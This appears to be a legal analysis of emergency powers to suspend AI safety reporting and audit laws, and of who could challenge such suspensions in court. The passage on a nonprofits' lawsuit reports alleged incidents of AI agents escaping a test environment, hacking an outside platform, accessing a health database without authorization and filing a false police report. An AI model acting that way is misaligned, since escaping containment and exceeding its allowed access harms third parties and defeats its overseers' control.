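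California Government Code section 8571 lets the governor suspend "any regulatory statute", as well as statutes on the procedure for state business and the rules of state agencies. To do so, the governor must determine and declare that strict compliance would "in any way prevent, hinder, or delay" efforts to reduce the effects of the emergency.

SB 53's 15-day incident reporting requirement clearly falls within "any regulatory statute". Section 8571 doesn't define the phrase, but it is hard to describe a law that requires private companies to report incidents, and penalizes large ones that don't, as anything else. The governor's declaration that compliance would hinder the emergency response is harder to justify. The reports go to the state's emergency office, so a warning about a deceptive model would seem to help the state respond to a cyber emergency. The governor could reply that the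 engineers who would write the report are busy fighting the attack. Because the statute covers hindering the response "in any way", distracting them for a few days might be enough. But that is a weak reason to suspend the requirement for 90 days, and no reason to excuse companies that the attack hasn't affected.

A court might not look that far, because section 8571 depends on what the governor "determines and declares". Officials would argue that a signed declaration is enough. A lawsuit about housing raises the same issue. After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom suspended SB 9, a state law that allows duplexes on land zoned for single houses, in the most fire-prone parts of the rebuilding areas. In the order, he relied on section 8571 and two related sections (Governor of California, 2025). His announcement, *Governor Newsom strengthens local control in Los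 Angeles burn scar areas* (2025), cited local fears that new building would crowd evacuation routes.

YIMBY Law, a housing advocacy group, sued in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Newsom Order on Duplexes in LA Wildfire Burn Zones Draws Suit*, 2025). The group claims in its petition that the governor acted two days after receiving a letter from Pacific Palisades that was really about neighborhood character (Davis Vanguard, *YIMBY Law Sues Governor over SB 9 Suspension in Los Angeles*, 2025). The challengers' lawyer said that SB 9 "in no way hinders the mitigation of an emergency" (Daily Journal, *Low-income housing groups sue to allow rezone of Palisades, Altadena fire areas*). The group also reportedly argues that a governor may not suspend laws in advance of speculative future crises (WRE News, *Housing Advocacy Group Sues Newsom Over Suspension of Duplex/ADU Ban*).

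A ruling on these arguments would be a closer precedent for an AI suspension than any pandemic case. The plaintiffs argue that the suspended law had nothing to do with the fires, and they don't seem to dispute that the fires were an emergency. The safety engineer might have to make the same argument about the AI safety law if the cyber crisis turned out to be genuine.

Section 8571 sets no time limit. The California Legislature's *Government Code section 8629* requires the governor to end the emergency as soon as conditions allow, and lets the Legislature end it at any time by concurrent resolution. The governor cannot veto that resolution, so California's lawmakers have a stronger check than Congress does. But ending the emergency also ends every other power it gave the governor. Legislators who thought the cyber crisis was real but the AI suspension was pointless would have to give up the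 whole emergency response or pass an ordinary bill, which the governor could veto.

### New York: thirty days and the smallest change

New York's governor could not lawfully sign the same order. The New York Legislature's *Suspension of other laws* (2021), section 29-a of the state's Executive Law, allows suspensions of up to 30 days. The governor may renew a suspension for up to 30 days at a time, but only after reconsidering all the relevant facts. An order that excused AI developers for 90 days at once would exceed that limit, however serious the crisis.

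Section 29-a also requires a closer connection to the disaster. The governor may suspend specific provisions "if compliance with such provisions would prevent, hinder, or delay" necessary action. Unlike California's section, Section 29-a does not mention the governor's determination, so a judge could more easily conclude that courts may review the connection. The suspension must also safeguard public health and welfare, be reasonably necessary to the disaster effort, and make the "minimum deviation" from the suspended law that the effort requires.

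An order excusing developers entirely from the RAISE Act's 72-hour incident reports would be hard to justify under the minimum deviation rule, because Section 29-a also lets the governor modify a requirement, for example by allowing ten days or accepting a phone call with the paperwork to follow. It would also be hard to justify under the health and welfare rule, since the reports exist to warn the state about incidents that could kill people. Giving developers under attack an extra week would probably satisfy both rules.

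New York's courts have enforced these limits mainly by reading suspension orders narrowly. Albany Law School's *Exploring the Emergency Powers of the Governor in New York State* found that no court had yet used the limits to invalidate an executive order, but that several had interpreted orders narrowly to keep deviations from the suspended law small. A developer that relied on a loosely worded order might therefore still have to report.

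*Brash v. Richards* (2021) shows that courts can also read the power broadly. A state appeals court had to decide whether Governor Andrew Cuomo's pandemic orders on court filing deadlines had stopped the clock or only postponed the deadlines that fell within the emergency. The court held that the orders had stopped the clock, relying on the clause in section 29-a that permits modification. If a similar AI order stopped the 72-hour clock one day into a developer's investigation, the developer would have 48 hours left when the order lapsed. If the order only postponed deadlines, the report would be due as soon as the order lapsed. Some pandemic rulings also need care because in 2020 the legislature temporarily gave the governor a broader power to issue directives, which it withdrew the next year.

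### Illinois: procedures for state business

The Illinois suspension power is worded like California's but omits a few words. California's covers any regulatory statute, "or" any statute on the procedure for state business. The Illinois General Assembly's *Emergency powers of the Governor* covers "any regulatory statute prescribing procedures for conduct of State business". On an ordinary reading, the Illinois governor can suspend rules about how the state buys supplies or holds hearings, but not a statute about how private companies behave.

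The Illinois AI law's audit duty requires a private developer to hire a private auditor, which is hard to describe as a procedure for state business. The governor's suspension power also applies only if strict compliance would hinder necessary action by the state's emergency management agency. An auditor working in a developer's offices would not normally do that.

The governor would have two other arguments. First, the same clause lets the governor suspend any state agency's rules, including rules that bind private companies. If the agency had made a rule about the form or timing of incident reports, the governor could suspend it, but the statutory duty would remain. Second, a catch-all clause, which follows a list of powers to ration and control goods, lets the governor use any other powers "necessary to promote and secure the safety and protection of the civilian population".

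If a court read the catch-all clause to cover safety audits, the limit on suspending statutes would be almost meaningless. The governor would also have to explain how canceling an audit of catastrophic risks protects civilians. The governor might be able to do so if the audit would expose security weaknesses during an attack, but delaying one auditor's visit would address that risk without suspending the duty for everyone.

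Illinois emergency powers last 30 days, but the governor can renew them. Gigafact notes that the statute has no explicit limit on renewals, and in *Fox Fire Tavern v. Pritzker* (2020) a state appeals court accepted repeated disaster proclamations for the same pandemic.

| State | Statutes the governor may suspend | Time limit | AI duty tested | Could the governor defend a suspension? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
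| California | Any regulatory statute, or one on state procedure | None fixed; ends with the emergency | 15-day incident report | Most easily, if the declaration gives a plausible link |
| New York | Specific provisions of any statute | 30 days, renewable | 72-hour incident report | A short extension, probably; a full waiver, with difficulty |
| Illinois | Regulatory statutes on procedures for state business | 30 days, renewable | Outside audit | Probably not, unless a court reads the catch-all clause broadly |

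Another reason California's governor is in the best position is that the state's appeals courts have already upheld an emergency power that goes further than suspending a statute.

### What courts decided about pandemic orders

In June 2020 Governor Newsom issued an order on polling places and postal ballots for the November election that displaced parts of the state's election law. State Assembly members James Gallagher and Kevin Kiley sued. A trial judge ruled that the governor could not amend statutes or make new ones, and barred him from doing so in any future emergency order. She noted that he had already issued more than 50 orders changing state statutes.

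In *Newsom v. Superior Court* (2021), the California Court of Appeal reversed. The challenge to the election order itself was moot because the election was over and new legislation had replaced the order. But the court held that the emergency law allows the governor to make rules that normally require legislation. It relied on *Government Code section 8627*, which gives the governor "all police power vested in the state" during a state of emergency. Police power is the general power to make laws for public health, safety and welfare. The court did not base its holding on section 8571, which it described as a "negative power to suspend unhelpful statutes".

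A governor doesn't need this wider power just to excuse incident reports. Even the trial judge said in her final judgment that the governor could suspend statutes under section 8571. A governor would need the wider power, in section 8627, to replace the written report with, for example, a weekly phone call from developers. On this point, California's law gives the executive more power than the student loan statute in *Biden v. Nebraska*.

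The Assembly members had also argued that the legislature could not constitutionally give the governor so much power. The appeals court disagreed because the emergency law's purpose, to coordinate responses to emergencies, gave the governor enough guidance, and because the legislature could end the emergency at any time. The state's Supreme Court declined to hear the case (At the Lectern, *Supreme Court won't hear challenge to Governor's emergency powers*, 2021).

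A second California appeals court followed that reasoning in *Ghost Golf, Inc. v. Newsom* (2024), brought by an indoor mini-golf business and a restaurant over pandemic closures. It added that courts can review what the governor does under the emergency law, a safeguard the earlier ruling had not mentioned. It cited *California Correctional Peace Officers' Association v. Schwarzenegger* (2008), in which the California Court of Appeal examined whether prison overcrowding was properly an emergency. The trial judge there had thought it was not, because prisons were the state's own responsibility. The appeals court answered, according to Courthouse News Service, that a governor may surely declare an emergency over a fire in a state park.

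The prison case establishes that California judges can compare a proclamation with the statutory definition. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat a suspected pretext, because nobody disputed that the overcrowding was dangerous.

A 90-day suspension would probably expire before an appeal was over. In *Ghost Golf*, the governor had withdrawn the closures in 2021, but the court decided the appeal anyway because it raised issues of broad public interest that were likely to recur. It noted that courts are reluctant to do this for disputes that are "essentially factual". California judges might therefore rule on whether section 8571 covers AI safety duties without deciding whether the cyber crisis justified the order.

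The Michigan Supreme Court reached the opposite result on delegation in *In re Certified Questions* (2020). Three medical businesses and a patient had sued in federal court over Governor Gretchen Whitmer's ban on nonessential procedures, and the federal judge asked the state court to explain Michigan law. Warner Norcross + Judd's *MI Supreme Court Rules Against Governor's Executive Orders* explains that the newer of the state's two emergency statutes required legislative approval after 28 days, and that the legislature had refused to extend the emergency beyond 30 April. The governor then relied on the other statute, from 1945, which had no such requirement.

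All seven justices of the Michigan Supreme Court agreed that the governor's authority under the newer statute had ended. The court also struck down the 1945 statute, by 4-3, as an unconstitutional transfer of legislative power because it was very broad, had no definite time limit and gave the governor too little guidance. Chief Justice Bridget McCormack, dissenting from a later order of the court, wrote that no reasonable reading of the precedents supported the majority. California's appeals court distinguished the Michigan case because California's legislature can end an emergency itself.

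Wisconsin law capped a state of emergency at 60 days unless the legislature extended it. In *Fabick v. Evers* (2021), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held, 4-3, that Governor Tony Evers could not get around that cap by declaring a new emergency over the same pandemic. The majority said it was judging whether he had acted lawfully, not whether he had acted wisely. Under a similar statute, an AI suspension that was lawful when issued could become unlawful on the 61st day, even if the attackers were still active.

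Connecticut's governor did better in *Casey v. Lamont* (2021). A pub owner challenged Governor Ned Lamont's limits on bars and restaurants, arguing that a pandemic was not a "serious disaster" under the state's emergency law and that the law gave him too much power. The Connecticut Supreme Court rejected both arguments. In one respect, Connecticut's law is the closest of the four states' laws to an AI suspension power, because it expressly lets the governor "modify or suspend" statutes that conflict with protecting public health. But the pub owner challenged new restrictions, so the ruling gives little guidance on cases where a governor removes a protection.

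The four courts mostly decided what the governor's powers covered, how long they lasted and whether the legislature could grant them, which they could do without judging how dangerous the virus was. None of them turned the case away as a political question. The federal political question test comes from the separation of powers in the US Constitution and does not bind state courts applying their own constitutions, though a state may adopt a similar one.

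The engineer would probably have to sue in state court in any case, because federal courts generally cannot order state officials to obey state law under *Pennhurst State School & Hospital v. Halderman* (1984).

### How much discretion a governor should have

The argument for giving governors broad discretion is that emergencies are hard to predict and require fast action. SCOCAblog's *The Governor's Powers* notes that California law requires no preliminary findings, only the governor's decision that the conditions for an emergency exist. In *Newsom*, the appeals court thought that detailed standards would defeat the purpose of a statute meant to cover fires, floods and pandemics. In a cyberattack on AI companies, the governor might also have to act within hours on confidential information. If the order proves unwise, the legislature can end the emergency.

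Critics doubt that last point most. The trial judge in *Newsom* called it "not a realistic or effective" protection. In *Ghost Golf*, the businesses objected that a governor could declare a new emergency, and the court answered that the legislature could pass another resolution. Wisconsin's Governor Evers did declare a new emergency in February 2021, on the same day the legislature voted to end the previous one, and a court ended the dispute.

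Others object to the breadth of the power. SCOCAblog's *It's time to amend the Emergency Services Act* acknowledges that most of the governor's emergency powers, including the power to suspend regulatory statutes, have limits, but argues that section 8627 has no such limits. SCOCAblog's *Does California still have a meaningful separation of powers doctrine* cites *Newsom* as the best evidence that California's courts no longer enforce the rule against giving away legislative power. If so, a challenger in California would do better to argue that the order falls outside section 8571 than that the section is unconstitutional.

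The critics have a stronger case when a governor lifts a safety duty than they had during the pandemic. A governor who closed bars could argue that people might die while the state waited for proof, whereas waiting for proof before suspending incident reporting leaves a protection in place. The need for speed may justify a short first order, but it is a much weaker argument in the third month, when officials have had time to gather evidence and the legislature has had time to act.

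## Who can sue, and over which official act

Suppose the President signed the Thursday order, and the safety engineer is right that no federal statute authorizes it. A federal judge could still dismiss her case without ruling on that argument. She must show that the order harms her in a way courts recognize, and she must challenge an official act that some law allows courts to review.

### Harm from a duty that someone else owed

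The U.S. Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court reads as requiring standing. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff needs an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. The challenged conduct must cause the injury, and a favorable ruling must be likely to remedy it.

In *Lujan*, conservation groups challenged the Interior Department's decision that federal agencies need not consult it about endangered species when they funded projects abroad. One member had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt, another had looked for elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka, and both said they meant to go back. The Court held that a plan to return "some day" did not show an imminent injury. It added that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish when the plaintiff objects to how the government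 regulates someone else.

Almost anyone who challenges a safety suspension has that problem. Anthropic did not have it in 2026, because the government had labeled the company itself a supply chain risk. Newswav reported that Anthropic responded with two lawsuits. The Thursday order puts no such burden on a developer.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) made it harder to sue over future harm. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with contacts abroad. The Court held, 5-4, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs' injury would occur only if officials chose to target those contacts, used this law rather than another, got a judge's approval, and then intercepted a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. Some plaintiffs had paid to travel and talk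 in person, but the Court said that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. The Court has also accepted a "substantial risk" of harm in some cases, a somewhat easier test.

*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) is closer to a safety suspension, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had loosened the safety conditions for prescribing the abortion drug mifepristone in 2016 and 2021. Doctors who oppose abortion and do not prescribe the drug sued, partly because they expected to have to treat patients with complications. The Court unanimously held that they lacked standing. Justice Kavanaugh asked whether an emergency room doctor could sue because an agency had raised a speed limit from 65 to 80 miles per hour, and reasoned that allowing such suits would let almost anyone challenge almost any policy. A hospital's security chief who expects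 more AI-driven attacks would lack standing for the same reason.

### Five possible plaintiffs

The first possible plaintiff is a San Francisco resident who fears an AI catastrophe. The order would hurt him only if a developer skipped a report that would have contained a warning, state officials were ready to act on that warning, and the model then injured him. This closely resembles the chain of guesses in *Clapper*. He could quote AI executives' own estimates of the chance of disaster, but those estimates concern AI as a whole, and he would need to show how much danger 90 days of missing reports adds.

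The federal appeals court in Washington has sometimes accepted added risk as an injury. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged exemptions for a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The added lifetime risk of skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 per person, which implied two to four extra cases among the group's nearly half a million members, and the court let the case proceed. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), then-Judge Kavanaugh wrote for the same court that a plaintiff must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after the increase. The consumer group Public Citizen had argued that a rule on tire pressure monitors was too lax, and it eventually lost because its statistics were inadequate. Nobody seems to have comparable figures for AI incident reports, so the resident would probably lose too.

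Some people have sued over AI risk as individuals. In the Scientific American essay *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, one plaintiff who brought product liability claims in federal court warns that AI could disrupt jobs in Hawaii and misrepresent the islands' culture. A plaintiff can sue over a harm that many people share, but must show how it has affected them personally or is about to.

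A researcher who studies developers' published safety reports has a better chance of being allowed to sue. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, as a political committee, which would have forced it to disclose its donations and spending. The Court held that the voters were injured because they could not get information that, on their reading, the statute required AIPAC to make public. This injury counted even though millions of other voters shared it.

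*Akins* would help the researcher considerably if a president suspended the publication duties in a federal law such as the proposed FRONTIER Act. It is less clear whether a state law like SB 53 can create the same injury in federal court. The researcher would also have to explain how the reports would have been useful, because the Court said in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that missing information must have some adverse effect. *Akins* is little help against the Thursday order, which suspends only the duty to report incidents. California keeps those reports confidential, so the researcher never had a right to read them.

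States usually rely on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) to show standing. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court ruled 5-4 that Massachusetts could sue because rising seas were taking coastal land the state owned. Massachusetts only had to show that regulating American cars would reduce the risk, not that it would stop the sea from rising. The majority also said that states deserve "special solicitude" in standing, a phrase several justices have since criticized.

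California wouldn't need special treatment to challenge a presidential order that claimed to override SB 53. States have an interest in enforcing their own laws, and California's emergency office would stop receiving reports that SB 53 entitles it to. If the President suspended a federal duty instead, California would have to show that some of its property or money was at risk, as Massachusetts did.

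The auditor can easily prove a loss if an order lifts an audit duty and a developer then cancels a signed contract, because the sum is known. But a plaintiff who sues a federal agency must usually also show that the statute protects or regulates interests like theirs. In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), the Court gave an example that resembles the auditor's situation. If an agency unlawfully stopped holding hearings on the record, the company that transcribes them would lose business, but it could not sue, because Congress requires such hearings for the benefit of the parties. The auditor could reply that later cases apply this test leniently, and that a statute that licenses auditors, as the FRONTIER Act would, plainly regulates them.

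The last possible plaintiff is a developer that keeps complying while its rivals stop. Courts readily treat lost sales as an injury, and since *Data Processing v. Camp* (1970) companies have challenged rulings that let new rivals into their markets. But if the order excuses every developer, it excuses this one too, and a judge may well say that a developer that keeps filing reports out of principle chose the expense.

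| Plaintiff | Suspension that is easiest to challenge | Suspension that is hardest to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | One that lifts protection against a specific danger nearby | One that lifts reporting in general |
| Researcher | One that stops publication under a federal law | One that stops only confidential reports |
| State | A federal order that displaces the state's own law | A federal order that lifts only a federal duty |
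| Auditor | One that cancels audits already under contract | One that postpones audits nobody has booked |
| Competitor | One that excuses named rivals | One that excuses every developer |

The engineer's best argument that she can sue is that a valid suspension would narrow her job protection if she told the Attorney General about the missing report. If her employer has warned her to keep quiet, the threat to her job is fairly concrete. Without a warning, the government would argue that she is guessing about what the company might do.

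### The nonprofits' suit over AI risk

Public Citizen is making a related argument in San Francisco Superior Court, where it and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November 2026. Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* reports that they bring a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want an immediate order that stops the companies from building or deploying systems more capable than their current best, and that bars AI systems from directing AI research autonomously. The suit challenges the companies' conduct, not a suspension or any other government act, so it matters here as a test of who can claim harm from AI risk.

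Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and hacked an outside platform. It then describes other alleged incidents, including unauthorized access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' own statements about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), from a small independent site, lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the deployment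 of systems that can escape their developers' control.

Those incidents happened to other people. The nonprofits say they were injured themselves because they had to divert resources from other planned work, according to an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This argument would probably fail in federal court. The court in the mifepristone case rejected the same argument from medical associations and said that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against the defendant.

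California's courts do not have to follow the federal rule. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, but the state's Supreme Court read that requirement generously in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A doctors' association had used staff time to respond to an insurer's policy on referrals. The court held that this could count as a loss if the association was defending its existing mission and not just preparing to sue. The Alliance for Secure AI, one of the four nonprofits, seems to fit that description well. Heat Initiative, a child safety group, has to show how frontier models relate to its existing work. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* quotes Heat Initiative's chief executive as saying that the group joined to protect children's "entire future", which a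 judge might find too broad.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from the companies the day after the filing, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December. If the court accepts the diverted staff time as grounds to sue, groups like these would have a useful precedent for challenging a governor's suspension in the same courts. California judges may also relax the usual requirement of a personal stake when someone asks them to make an official perform a public duty. The engineer might therefore find it easier to sue a governor than a president.

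Attorneys general don't have to prove a loss under the Unfair Competition Law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses that law and a public nuisance statute against OpenAI over the July attack. An order suspending SB 53 would not affect the nuisance claim. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state courts on 14 October. Those states want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

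### Why plaintiffs sue the agency

A plaintiff with standing still needs a law that allows the suit. The usual choice against federal officials is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets courts set aside agency action that is unlawful or arbitrary. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the APA. Massachusetts had lost a seat in the House of Representatives because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees overseas. The state could not use the APA against the department either, because the department's report had no direct effect until the president sent the final figures to Congress. The Court still considered the state's constitutional claims.

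Two years later, Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, claiming that officials had broken the procedures in the base closure law. To get around *Franklin*, they argued that a president who exceeds a statute also violates the separation of powers, which would make their claim constitutional. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Court held that exceeding a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that when a statute leaves a decision to the president's discretion, courts cannot review how he uses it.

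*Dalton* would not protect the Thursday order from every challenge. The engineer can argue that IEEPA contains no power to suspend safety duties, so the President has no discretion to use. She would have a much harder case if she argued that he has the power but used it for a bad reason. The federal appeals court in Washington relied on a similar distinction in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). President Clinton had ordered agencies not to contract with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Business groups sued the Secretary of Labor, who was to carry out the order, and the court struck it down because it conflicted with federal labor law. But in *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025), a panel of the same court used *Dalton* to reject constitutional claims over frozen foreign aid, because the plaintiffs' complaint was in substance that the President had disobeyed spending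 statutes.

The business groups in *Reich* had brought an ultra vires claim, which alleges that an official acted outside their legal powers. *NRC v. Texas* (2025) narrowed such claims. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. Texas and a local landowner objected, but neither was a party to the licensing proceeding, so they could not seek court review in the ordinary way. Six justices refused to let them use an ultra vires claim instead. The majority said that such claims rarely succeed. The agency must have acted entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute, and the claim is unavailable where Congress has provided another adequate route to review.

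The "specific prohibition" requirement would be a problem for the engineer, since no statute forbids a president from suspending AI safety duties. She could argue that the Court was describing agencies that misread their own statutes, and that a president acting without any statutory authority is a different case. The Court has not decided whether that distinction matters.

A suit against the agency that carries out the order avoids much of the difficulty. If the Commerce Department published a notice telling developers to stop filing reports, a plaintiff could challenge the notice under the APA, and the judge could give orders to a cabinet secretary rather than the President. *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017) is a good model. The EPA had suspended, for 90 days, parts of a rule that required oil and gas companies to look for methane leaks. It told the court that a temporary pause was not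 a final decision and so was not reviewable. The appeals court disagreed, because the pause freed companies from a binding duty, and it threw out the suspension less than a month after the EPA had published it. (The plaintiff must still pick the right court. In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of one tariff suit because only the trade court could hear it.)

A president can make a suspension harder to challenge by writing it so that no agency has to act. An order saying that developers "need not" file reports takes effect when they don't file. California could respond by suing a developer over a missed report. The developer would raise the order as a defense, and the judge would have to decide whether the order was valid even though nobody had sued the President. Courts have long tested executive orders this way. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court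 held a navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship, although he was following presidential instructions, because those instructions went further than the statute. But only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the engineer would have to persuade him to sue.

### When officials just stop enforcing

An administration might leave a federal duty in place but announce that it won't enforce it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to act against lethal injections that used drugs it had not approved for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that such refusals are presumptively unreviewable, because an agency has to choose how to spend its resources and a judge usually has no legal standard for reviewing that choice. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption if Congress has told the agency when to enforce. The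 Court left open whether judges can review a policy so extreme that the agency abandons its responsibilities.

*United States v. Texas* (2023) added a barrier to standing. Texas and Louisiana claimed that immigration law required more arrests than the Biden administration was making, and that the states were paying for the difference. Eight justices found no standing. Five of them reasoned that a plaintiff ordinarily has no legally recognized interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else. But they said the result might differ if the executive wholly abandoned enforcement, or if its policy also gave people legal benefits or a legal status.

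A formal suspension looks more like granting a legal benefit, because it makes a developer's silence lawful. The Court drew a similar line in *DHS v. Regents* (2020), when it reviewed the ending of a program for immigrants who had arrived as children. The program spared people from deportation and also made them eligible to work.

Suspending a law and declining to enforce it can be hard to tell apart. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce, for 75 days, a law that penalized app stores for carrying TikTok while it remained under Chinese control. He extended the pause several times, and the Justice Department sent letters telling companies including Apple and Google that they had incurred no liability. Similar letters would give AI developers most of the benefit of a suspension, while the government could tell a court that it was only setting enforcement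 priorities. No president could do this with SB 53, because California enforces it.

### The border wall waiver

Congress can also restrict review in the statute that grants the power. The best-known example concerns barriers on the Mexican border. A 1996 law let the Attorney General waive two environmental statutes to build them. The REAL ID Act of 2005 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive "all legal requirements" if the Secretary decides, in his or her "sole discretion", that this is necessary to build the barriers quickly. A waiver takes effect when the Secretary publishes it and doesn't require a declaration of emergency. In 2008 Secretary Michael Chertoff waived more than 30 federal laws, and related state and local rules, along hundreds of miles of border.

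A waiver can be challenged in court only on the ground that it violates the Constitution. The plaintiff has 60 days to file the claim in a federal district court. The losing side has no ordinary appeal and can only ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

Constitutional challenges have had little success. Before the ruling in *Defenders of Wildlife v. Chertoff* (2007), a judge temporarily halted barrier construction in an Arizona conservation area for lack of environmental review, and the Secretary then waived the review law and 19 others. The challengers argued that the waiver amounted to repealing statutes, which a single official cannot do. The judge disagreed because the laws remained in force for everything except the barrier, and she found that Congress had given the Secretary enough guidance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

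Judges have disagreed about whether courts may decide if a project falls within the waiver power. In 2019 a federal appeals court in California held that it could decide whether the statute authorized certain border projects, and ruled for the government. The same year, in *Center for Biological Diversity v. McAleenan*, Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson, now a Supreme Court justice, held that the Act barred even a claim that the Secretary had exceeded his powers under it. She also rejected the constitutional claims.

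If Congress added a clause like this to an AI safety law, the engineer would lose most of her arguments. She could still argue that Congress had delegated too much power, but that argument failed in the border cases. She could not argue that the reports had nothing to do with the crisis or, on Judge Jackson's reading, that the waiver went beyond the statute. The NEA and IEEPA contain no such clause, so a president who relied on them would need another argument against review, most obviously the political question doctrine.

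## The US political question test, applied to a suspension

If the engineer sued over the President's version of the Thursday order, the government's lawyers would probably ask the judge to dismiss her case as a political question. They would argue that the Constitution leaves emergencies to the President and Congress, no matter who sues or how much the order harms that person.

The Supreme Court seldom accepts this argument. It has dismissed only three cases as political questions since the 1930s, according to Glass's *Partisan Emergencies* (2025). The engineer's case would start in a lower federal court. The Congressional Research Service's *The Political Question Doctrine* explains that lower federal courts use the doctrine more freely, especially in foreign policy cases.

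### Six factors, and the two that matter most

The modern test comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962). Tennessee was still dividing the seats in its legislature under a 1901 statute, although many people had since moved to the cities, and city voters complained that their votes counted for less. The Supreme Court held, 6-2, that federal courts could hear the case. The dispute was certainly about politics, but as UMKC School of Law's *Constitutional Limitations on the Judicial Power* explains, the Court did not think that this made it a political question. Justice William Brennan listed six signs of a real one:

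1. The Constitution's text gives the issue to Congress or the president.
2. Judges have no legal standard that they could find and apply.
3. A judge could not decide without first making a policy choice that does not belong to courts.
4. An independent ruling would show a lack of respect for another branch.
5. The country has an unusual need to stick to a political decision already made.
6. Conflicting answers from different branches could embarrass the country.

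A judge should dismiss only if one of these factors is inseparable from the case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, concurring in the Supreme Court's *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), wrote that the last three, which concern prudence, would rarely justify dismissal on their own. The majority quoted only the first two, which are commitment of the issue to another branch and lack of a standard for resolving it.

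The clearest case of the Constitution committing a question to another branch is *Nixon v. United States* (1993). Walter Nixon, a federal judge, went to prison for lying to a grand jury but refused to resign. The House impeached him, a committee of senators heard the witnesses, and the full Senate voted to remove him. He argued that the whole Senate should have heard the evidence, because the Constitution requires the Senate to "try" impeachments. The Supreme Court refused to decide the question because the Constitution gives the Senate the "sole Power" to try impeachments, and because the justices thought the word "try" too imprecise for a court to enforce.

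A president who suspends AI safety duties can't cite any constitutional clause that gives him sole power over emergencies. The Constitution makes him commander in chief and gives him much of the conduct of foreign affairs, but its main provisions on rebellion and invasion are in Article I, which deals mostly with Congress.

In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), voters challenged congressional districts that Republicans in North Carolina and Democrats in Maryland had drawn to favor their own parties. Five justices accepted that the results could seem unjust but held that federal courts could not review them, because the Constitution provides no standard for how much partisan advantage is too much. They noted that state constitutions and statutes can give state courts a standard to apply. A legislature can do the same for emergencies by specifying in a statute when an official may suspend a duty.

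In *Zivotofsky*, the government lost on both factors. Congress had passed a law that let American citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth on their passports. The State Department refused to do this for a boy born there in 2002, because it took no position on the city's political status. Two lower courts dismissed his case because they thought they would have to decide that status. Eight justices disagreed. The boy was asking whether he could enforce a statute and whether it was constitutional, which the Supreme Court called a "familiar judicial exercise".

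The engineer can frame her claim as a question about the meaning of a statute, as the justices did when they restated his claim. She can ask whether IEEPA lets a president excuse companies from a state reporting law. If she instead asks the court to declare that the cyber crisis does not justify the order, she risks dismissal.

### Reading a statute and judging a threat

The boy was enforcing a right that Congress had given him personally, but the engineer has no such right to her employer's incident reports. The Supreme Court's *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986) is closer to her situation, because the plaintiffs complained that the government had excused someone else from a penalty.

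Congress had told the Commerce Secretary to certify any country whose whaling would "diminish the effectiveness" of an international whaling convention. Certification would require the United States to cut that country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half. Japan was exceeding the convention's quotas, but the Secretary agreed in 1984 not to certify it in return for its promise to end commercial whaling by 1988. Conservation groups sued to force him to certify Japan.

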